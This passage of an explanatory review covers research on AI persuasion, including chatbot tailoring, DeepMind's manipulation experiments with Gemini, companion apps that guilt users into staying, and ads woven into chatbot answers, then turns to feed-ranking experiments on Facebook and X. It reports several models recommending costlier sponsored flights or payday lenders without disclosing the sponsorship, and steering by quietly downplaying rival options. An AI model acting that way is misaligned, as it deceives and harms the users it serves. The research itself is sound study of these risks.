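| Hackenburg and colleagues | A whole conversation | Initial opinion and the reasons for it, sometimes with nine other facts | The same kind of conversation without the data | 0.43 points more on a 0–100 scale |

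The figure of 81.2% is by far the most impressive, but it doesn't isolate tailoring. If the odds of agreement had been even after a debate between two people, a rise of 81.2% would take the probability from 50% to 64%. However, the people in this comparison had no personal data about their opponents, so GPT-4 differed from them in two ways. In terms of odds,

1.812 = (GPT-4 without data ÷ person without data) × (GPT-4 with data ÷ GPT-4 without data).

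Only the second factor measures the effect of tailoring. If GPT-4 without personal data already raised the odds by 50%, tailoring would raise them by a further 21%, but if it already raised them by 80%, tailoring would add almost nothing.

Hackenburg and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, testing three ways of tailoring. They put the listener's initial opinion and written reasons into the chatbot's instructions. They trained models further on conversations paired with this information and nine other facts about the listener, such as age and party. They also trained a reward model on all this information to choose the replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Simply telling the chatbot to supply facts added 2.3 points. The gain from tailoring is real, and a campaign that already has the data would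 have no reason to forgo it, but it hardly justifies the fears about tailoring.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe how easily researchers can attribute persuasion to tailoring when something else caused it. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, personalisation at first looked like the chatbots' most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, they found no significant difference between that group and the personalised one. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but every conversation was personalised, so we can't tell from the results whether an untailored chatbot would have done as well.

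### Tailoring that misfires

A tailored message can also be worse than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short posts for cancer charities and let them split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, some of them for one of 24 groups defined by age, sex, politics and religion. Some participants were deliberately shown posts written for a group unlike their own. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal aimed at a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

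In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%. The gain from correct tailoring was worth about a quarter of a cent. Participants in the second experiment also rated how persuasive GPT-4.5's posts were, from 1 to 7. Correctly tailored and generic posts scored about the same (4.93 and 4.94), while wrongly tailored ones scored 4.55. Real profiles are seldom wrong about everything at once, so the penalty for ordinary mistakes is probably smaller.

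Even accurate tailoring can distract from a message. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 British adults to judge a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for an invented city. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but with some people it added analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, with some it used a warm tone with praise and emojis, and with some it did both. The plain version, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. The effect was about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale with the analogies alone, and also with the warm tone alone. The version with both did about as well as the plain one.

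The analogies made answers about 21 words longer without adding information about floods, which may have diluted the argument. Once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, neither the analogies nor the warm tone had a significant effect alone. More than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they got. The changes in presentation affected people's confidence but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

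### Heartbeats and memories

A chatbot might be more persuasive if it receives information about how a person is reacting. For *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these signals. Before participants learned about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all the conversations, they moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had them, although the margin of error ran from 0.06 to 1.07.

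When the chatbot received the signals, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, but it had no such instructions without them. It also used question marks in 68% of its replies with the signals and 92% without them. People may find a chatbot more persuasive when it asks fewer questions and makes more assertions. A fairer test would give the comparison chatbot the same instructions, along with another person's heartbeat data.

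In the longest comparison, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and psychology. The chatbots were there to give advice and were not instructed to persuade anyone of a position.

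People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. On the outcomes the researchers had named in advance, the personalised groups did not feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions, report sharing more about themselves or regret what they had shared. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups. One exception to the lack of effect was that, over the same period, participants became less comfortable asking human experts for advice if their chatbot had a memory or no personal data, but not if it had the questionnaire profile.

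Other differences came from exploratory analyses, where chance findings are more likely. People whose chatbot had a memory disclosed facts, feelings and opinions 3.34 times per conversation on average, compared with 3.04 for the group without personalisation. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. The number of disclosures also rose faster from day to day in the memory group. If that pattern is real, personalisation could reinforce itself, because people would tell a chatbot with a memory more about themselves, giving it more information to use in personalising its replies.

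After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.35 s.d. with memory and 0.41 s.d. with the questionnaire. The memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, and differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions to personalise. The wording of those instructions may therefore have caused the gap, rather than people's dislike of a stranger who seems to know them. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the questionnaire group.

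### Why the results conflict

Perhaps tailoring had little effect because the personal data used were not informative enough. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that tailoring a message to someone's age or party should not work if that trait is unimportant to them, and that researchers should use personality or moral values instead. The positive results for personality fit this argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots each listener's own explanation of their opinion, which is about as relevant as personal information can be, and tailoring still increased persuasion by less than a point.

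A better explanation may be that the generic messages are already strong. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and only by as much as their responses differ. Suppose the audience of a campaign for a bus subsidy is half parents and half pensioners, and an argument about school runs and one about hospital visits change their support as follows:

| Argument | Parents | Pensioners | Average |
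|---|---|---|---|
| School runs | 6 points | 4 points | 5.0 |
| Hospital visits | 3 points | 5 points | 4.0 |
| The better one for each group | 6 points | 5 points | 5.5 |

In this invented case, perfect tailoring beats the best single argument by only half a point. People who get the wrong argument move 3.5 points on average, so if the profiles are right 75% of the time, the average effect is 0.75 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 5.0, the same as for the best single argument. A chatbot can also make both arguments to everyone, while an advert has no room for both. Even an "untailored" chatbot can respond when a listener says that her mother needs the bus to get to hospital, so a profile adds less when people talk about themselves in the conversation.

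This would explain why tailoring adds so little to political conversations, while studies of short messages sometimes find a larger effect. It doesn't explain why Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailoring a single message. Their study could only detect differences of about two points or more, though, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The results probably also depend on how persuasion is measured. The 2024 studies by Matz and colleagues relied partly on people's ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people may give a high rating to a message that suits them without changing their minds.

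The remaining possibility is that the studies were too short. Most tested one message or one conversation, and five days is not long compared with the years some people spend using a chatbot. Few studies have tested whether the effect of tailoring grows with time, and none has shown that it does.

### Choosing the audience

Personal data can help a campaign even if it sends everyone the same message. Suppose one voter in ten is persuadable, and an advert wins over one in twenty of the persuadable voters who see it and nobody else. If the campaign shows the advert to 100,000 voters at random, it wins 500 votes. If it buys a list on which half the voters are persuadable and shows the same advert to 100,000 people on the list, it wins 2,500 votes, five times as many.

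The Canadian firm AggregateIQ, which placed Facebook adverts for Vote Leave and other campaigns, sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed, according to the ICO. The petition experiments suggest that a campaign could use this kind of sorting to send arguments to its opponents and requests for signatures to its supporters.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, measured how much Facebook's choice of audience affects clicks on adverts. For some of their 1,810 American participants, a browser extension replaced the adverts Facebook had selected for them with adverts selected for other people. For a control group, the extension replaced each advert with itself, in case the replacement process affected behaviour. Over six weeks, clicks on adverts fell by 0.25 standard deviations in the group shown other people's adverts. The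 extension did not change the content of any advert, so the fall came entirely from changing who saw it.

Those adverts were mostly commercial, and it is easier to guess who wants running shoes than who might change their vote. Clicking on an advert also doesn't mean that someone will buy the product, and it is even weaker evidence that an advert could change a vote. Still, the result suggests that personal data can be useful to a persuader, even though the findings on tailored wording are weak.

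### What months of chat history would add

A long chat history can reveal things a person would not think to write on a questionnaire, such as which arguments have changed their mind, what they worry about and whom they trust. This extra information might affect how persuasive a tailored message is. Akbulut and colleagues say that their chatbots used only what people had stated and were not instructed to infer anything further. An LLM with access to a year of someone's conversations could infer much more.

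Researchers could test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive by recruiting people willing to share several months of real conversations and randomly assigning them to one of three versions of a persuasive chatbot. One version would have the person's own history, one would have a stranger's history of similar length, and one would have no history. All three would have the same instructions to personalise, so that any difference came from the data rather than the prompt. The researchers could also give some people's chatbots a month of history and others a year, to see whether more data makes the chatbot more persuasive. They would need to measure actions as well as opinions, and follow up weeks later.

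An experiment with about 2,500 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain from tailoring, if opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. That would be enough to find out whether using chat histories makes tailoring powerful. Detecting a gain as small as 0.43 points would take about 53,000 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for people's initial opinions. The companies that store the conversations could run an experiment of that size much more easily than anyone else.

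## Can a chatbot steer people without their noticing?

A company that holds a year of someone's conversations also writes its chatbot's standing instructions, which the user normally cannot see. In most of the experiments on political persuasion, people could tell that the chatbot was arguing for a position and could allow for that. But a woman who asks which sleeping tablet to buy assumes that the chatbot is trying to help her, so she has no reason to discount its answer as she would a salesman's. Steering her this way would be covert because she doesn't know what the company has told the chatbot to achieve, or who is paying for it.

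*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, because manipulation tries to bypass a person's ability to reason. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. Suppose a chatbot frightens a man about his children's future to make him buy life insurance that evening. If he ignores it, he suffers only process harm. If he buys a bad policy, he suffers outcome harm too. If the policy happens to suit him, he benefits from it but has still suffered process harm.

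Researchers measure a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, usually reported as the share of its replies that contain one. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, compared with similar people who did not. Efficacy is a rough guide to outcome harm, because it also counts people who were persuaded by good arguments and people who benefited from changing their minds.

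### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the largest study to measure both. Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They ran three experiments in each country, one each on policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the United States) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

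Everyone first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, people read six cards that favoured one side.
- In the non-explicit condition, people had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side, but also an instruction not to deceive them or invent information.
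- In the explicit condition, Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal, and its instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint of the scale, calculated from the study's published counts.

| Subject | Cards only | Chatbot, non-explicit | Chatbot, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
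| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbot had by far its largest effect in finance. In health, the non-explicit version was no better than the cards at changing people's minds, and worse at strengthening the views of people who already leaned towards the position it promoted. This does not establish that people are harder to manipulate about their health, because the health cards carried what looked like reviews from other users and were more persuasive than the cards on the other subjects. People also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it less engaging.

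Actions changed less than opinions. In the policy experiments, 34% of the control group agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of the two chatbot groups. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance. In finance, 52% of the control group staked some of a real bonus on the investment plan they had chosen, compared with 60% and 62% of the chatbot groups. In health, the chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people asked to see an adviser or gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

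Results from one country also did not reliably predict results in another. Indian participants were the most willing to act in the policy and health experiments, even though their existing views strengthened less often than those of British and American participants.

Few people seem to have realised how one-sided the conversations were. People in the policy experiments rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective, and the average was 3.7 out of 5 for the non-explicit version and 3.5 for the explicit version. The finance ratings were similar. In both policy and finance, people also tended to agree that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

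The funds, supplements and charities in the study were invented, and DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. King describes the experiments as simulated misuse, which fits the explicit condition well. But the non-explicit instructions, to promote one option without lying, are much closer to what an ordinary business might give its sales chatbot.

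### Why more tactics did not mean more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another LLM to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency, pressure to conform and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit one. Despite this gap, Gemini changed the minds of similar shares of the people who disagreed with it, 49% in the explicit condition and 46% in the non-explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance.

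The results for finance and health complicate this a little. Across all three subjects, the explicit version did significantly better than the non-explicit one on three of the six measures of belief (one in finance and both in health) and on none of the six measures of action. But people in the health experiments also rated the explicit version as more knowledgeable and more helpful, which may be why it persuaded more of them. The researchers did not count tactics in the health or finance conversations.

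People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, such as the news media. No tactic was linked to how people behaved.

Fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have turned to them when it was already failing to persuade. Suppose 10% of stubborn people change their minds after an ordinary argument and 15% after an appeal to guilt, while 50% of open-minded people change their minds either way. If the model uses guilt only on the stubborn, the success rate will be 15% in conversations with guilt and 50% in those without it. Guilt will seem to make the model less persuasive even though it helped. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the individual tactics.

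The ordinary arguments may also have produced most of the effect in both versions, as facts did in the political experiments. The count of tactics is also imprecise, because the LLM that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of hard cases. A developer cannot conclude from a low count of tactics that a chatbot is unable to lead people astray, since the version that used far fewer of them was nearly as effective on policy and finance.

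### Goodbyes on companion apps

DeepMind did not test companionship, where a chatbot might have more emotional influence over people. Companion chatbots are designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and many of their makers earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

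In one audit, simulated users ended 1,200 conversations on six popular companion apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to their goodbyes used an emotional tactic to delay them. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo that the user would miss, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The sixth app, which is meant to support well-being, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can do without them. The audit could not establish whether the other companies had asked for this behaviour or their models had learned it in training, as chatbots trained on users' ratings can.

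The researchers then tested the tactics on American adults in controlled chats. After saying goodbye, people who faced the most effective tactics sent up to 14 times as many messages as people who got a plain farewell. It takes only a few extra messages to produce that ratio, because people who get a plain farewell have little reason to write more. Those who stayed did so out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

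Users also disliked the tactics when they recognised them. In a final experiment, people who saw manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. Hinting that the user would miss something drew less resentment and was among the best tactics for keeping people from leaving. A company that tested farewells for both engagement and complaints might therefore choose that tactic.

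### Adverts beside the answer

Advertising also gives the makers of general-purpose chatbots a reason to steer people. ChatGPT shows labelled adverts beside its answers. A chatbot can also include a sponsor's message in the answer itself, but most of the evidence on this comes from chatbots that researchers built or instructed to do it.

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The test began on 9 February for logged-in American adults using the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company later said it would add Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Within six weeks, the adverts were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a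 year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Google had already extended adverts in the AI summaries above its search results to desktop computers in May 2025.

ChatGPT's adverts appear separately from the answer. For example, someone who asks for recipe ideas may see an advert for a grocery delivery service underneath (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The software chooses the advert based on the subject of the current conversation. If the user has left personalisation on, it also uses what OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience". OpenAI's announcement of the adverts, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, was more specific and named past chats and past interactions with adverts. OpenAI shows no adverts to subscribers to the Plus, Pro and business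 plans, or to users it identifies as under 18, partly by predicting their age.

OpenAI promises that conversations stay private, but an advertiser whose advert appears in conversations about debt may still learn something about the people who click on it.

Outside researchers have begun to check which adverts ChatGPT users see. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran a sock-puppet audit with 91 invented accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. Using 335 prompts, they collected 3,602 adverts, about 40 per account, from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Such an audit can show that poorer accounts see different adverts from richer ones, but not whether OpenAI's software or the advertisers' choices caused the difference.

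SE Ranking, a company that sells tools to marketers, reports a larger count in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. Across more than 50,000 commercial prompts, 26% of answers came with an advert, and none came with more than one. About one advert in seven was unrelated to the prompt. Adverts appeared on 29% of healthcare prompts, compared with 3% in Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine. Ordinary conversations would produce fewer adverts, since most of them are not about what to buy.

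OpenAI also says that adverts do not influence the answers. In 96% of the cases SE Ranking recorded, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source, so companies are probably not simply buying citations. This is weak evidence against subtler influence, because an answer can favour a brand without citing its website. A better check would be to compare how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts to advertise, and to track rivals that never advertise over the same period.

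### Adverts inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of adverts inside a chatbot's answers in *GenAI Advertising*. They built a copy of ChatGPT that ran a few steps before each reply. If a user asked for a plan to see Seoul like a local, the software filed the request under tourist destinations and used the conversation to guess the user's age, interests and personality. It then picked one of ten products listed for that topic and instructed the model to work it into the reply.

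In AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), researchers describe an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots: one without adverts, one with unlabelled adverts, and one with the same adverts and a notice. The participants did not know that the study was about advertising. They found replies with unlabelled adverts more credible and helpful than replies without adverts. Of those shown the notice, 49% still did not spot any adverts, although as a group they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Many people had seen a product mentioned without thinking of it as an advert. When the researchers told them about the adverts, participants called the practice manipulative.

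The study had only about 60 people per chatbot, so it could have missed moderate differences, as a discussant noted in slides published by the US Federal Trade Commission. The discussant also asked whether adverts in search results would have fared any better, which could not be determined from the experiment.

A much larger experiment did include a search engine. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants unaffected by sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which did not differ significantly.

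| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Suspected any bias and could say which books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

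(The last column is an average score, which gives partial credit to people who named some books wrongly.)

The chatbot's arguments had a large effect, but putting sponsored books first had little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels and a warning could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced its success by a third, but it was still much more persuasive than the search engine.

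The chatbots steered people more by playing down the other books than by praising the sponsored ones. They praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, so praise could not explain why some conversations succeeded and others failed. In the conversations that succeeded, the chatbot more often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly. This steering is hard for a reader to notice because each description may be accurate, and the bias appears only when someone compares them.

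The stakes were low. After choosing, people could swap their book for one dollar, and more than 60% in every group did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Many evidently did not care much which book they had picked, and people who don't care are easy to steer. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely than the others to give up their book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

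A sponsored book was also as good as any other on average, so the harm was mainly in how people were steered. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advice that left people worse off. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as effective when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less.

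Labels therefore had little effect in either experiment. This result may not apply to ChatGPT's adverts, because they appear in a separate, labelled block and, if OpenAI keeps its promise, the model does not argue for the product.

### When the sponsor and the user want different things

Whether a chatbot promotes a sponsor's bad deal also depends on the model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain airlines that paid commission. Simulated customers then asked for a recommendation, and the models had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one costing little more than half as much.

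Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). The richer customers had not agreed to pay more because of their wealth, though one could argue that they would miss the money less.

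In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and in about nine out of ten of those cases it did not mention the sponsorship. The average rate of nondisclosure across all the models was 65%. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a check for accuracy alone would not have flagged any of these conversations.

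The most troubling result concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time. A model can therefore refuse to promote a harmful product, but a company that wants to promote it can choose a different model.

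Wu and colleagues simulated all the customers, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They also found that most of the models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to act only in the customer's interest, so a company can usually make its assistant more honest by giving it that instruction. GPT-5.1 was an exception, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to do this.

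*Just Ask for a Table*, a follow-up study of twelve models, found that sponsored recommendations fell sharply when customers added a short request for a table, presumably because a table puts the two prices next to each other. But customers have to suspect the chatbot before they think of this, and most of the people in these experiments did not suspect it.

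## Do social media feed algorithms change political views?

A feed can influence people through its ranking, which determines which of other people's posts they see. Critics suspect that ranking shows people mostly views they already hold (the writer Eli Pariser called this a "filter bubble"), leads some of them towards extremism, or makes them hostile to political opponents. To test this, researchers have moved some users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. The best-known experiment, on Facebook and Instagram, found no effect on political attitudes. A later one on X found that the ranked feed moved some people's opinions to the right.

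### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. They gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months from 24 September and left the others with the usual ranking.

The chronological feed made people much less active on the platforms and cut the time they spent there. On both platforms, it showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

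None of this significantly changed their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. The experiment could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 s.d. In the United States, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 s.d. between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 s.d. a year. The experiment therefore makes a large effect over a few months unlikely, but it could have missed the effect of a feed that added 0.02 s.d. every year.

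In another experiment from the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and also found no effect on polarisation (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Another team removed reshared posts. According to the science news service Scimex, this cut political news in people's feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarisation did not change significantly, but people knew less about the news.

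### Meta's emergency measures

Meta altered its ranking while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper, even though the changes affected the ranked feed used as the comparison.

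In an experiment by Guess and colleagues, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped the experiment. Much of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore have been temporary.

A rough calculation suggests that the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content without the emergency measures. It had 59.1 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, it would have had 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8 without them, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so this is only a guide.

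The public knows what 12 of the 63 measures did because a memo leaked from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes several of them. Facebook demoted posts that its software flagged as possibly inciting violence, posts with keywords about voter fraud, and posts from publishers with low quality ratings. It had withdrawn some of these measures by early December, before the experiment ended.

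Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not show whether Facebook's ordinary ranking would have affected attitudes even though the more cautious version did not.

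A different criticism would apply even if Meta had changed nothing. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that these experiments do not address whether ranking by engagement encourages people to produce divisive content. If politicians write angrier posts because angry posts spread further, both groups in an experiment may see them, so comparing the groups would not reveal that harm.

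### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that also switched it on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had used the ranked feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one.

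This amounted to two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared the 580 they switched to the algorithmic feed with the 626 who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those they switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Moved to the algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
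|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |

(Because of rounding, some effects differ slightly from the gap between the percentages.)

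All three effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm on also made people use X more.

People who got the algorithmic feed moved to the right on issues in the news, but neither experiment detectably changed partisanship or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to one's own). The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

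### Why switching it off did not reverse the change

Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed, ranked and chronological. Conservative posts were more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed (17.1%, against 14.6%), and so, slightly, were liberal posts. The ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, against 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5%).

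The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. Suppose a man sees an activist's post about the border in his ranked feed, likes it and follows the account. He will then keep seeing the activist's posts if he switches to the chronological feed. A woman who has used the ranked feed for years has probably already found the activists she likes, and most of them will remain in her feed if she switches to the chronological one.

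The data fit this explanation. People who moved to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not detectably change. By the end, people who had moved to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not, though this figure comes from the small group who ran the extension. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed.

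### About 1,200 people

All the evidence that X's algorithm changed opinions comes from the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed. The ranked feed was the default, so these people had opted out of it. They were also slightly older than the other participants, more often had a degree, and more often used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the results to match the two groups on such traits and got similar results, but they could not rule out differences they had not measured. For example, people who dislike having software choose their posts might react to a ranked feed more strongly than most users, or be more wary of it.

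Seven weeks without the algorithm made no detectable difference to the politics of the other three-quarters. The algorithm may have moved them to the right when they first used it, with the accounts they followed keeping them there, or it may never have affected them. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning the two feeds to people who have just opened an account and have not yet followed anyone.

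The result may not describe X today either, because the experiment took place about a year before Elon Musk, the owner, endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking since. The effect could now be larger, smaller or reversed. Musk's ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) raises the possibility that such gaps come from differences in how left- and right-leaning accounts behave. If conservative activists write posts that draw more replies, a formula that rewards replies will favour them even if nobody at the company intends it.

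### Hiding hostile posts

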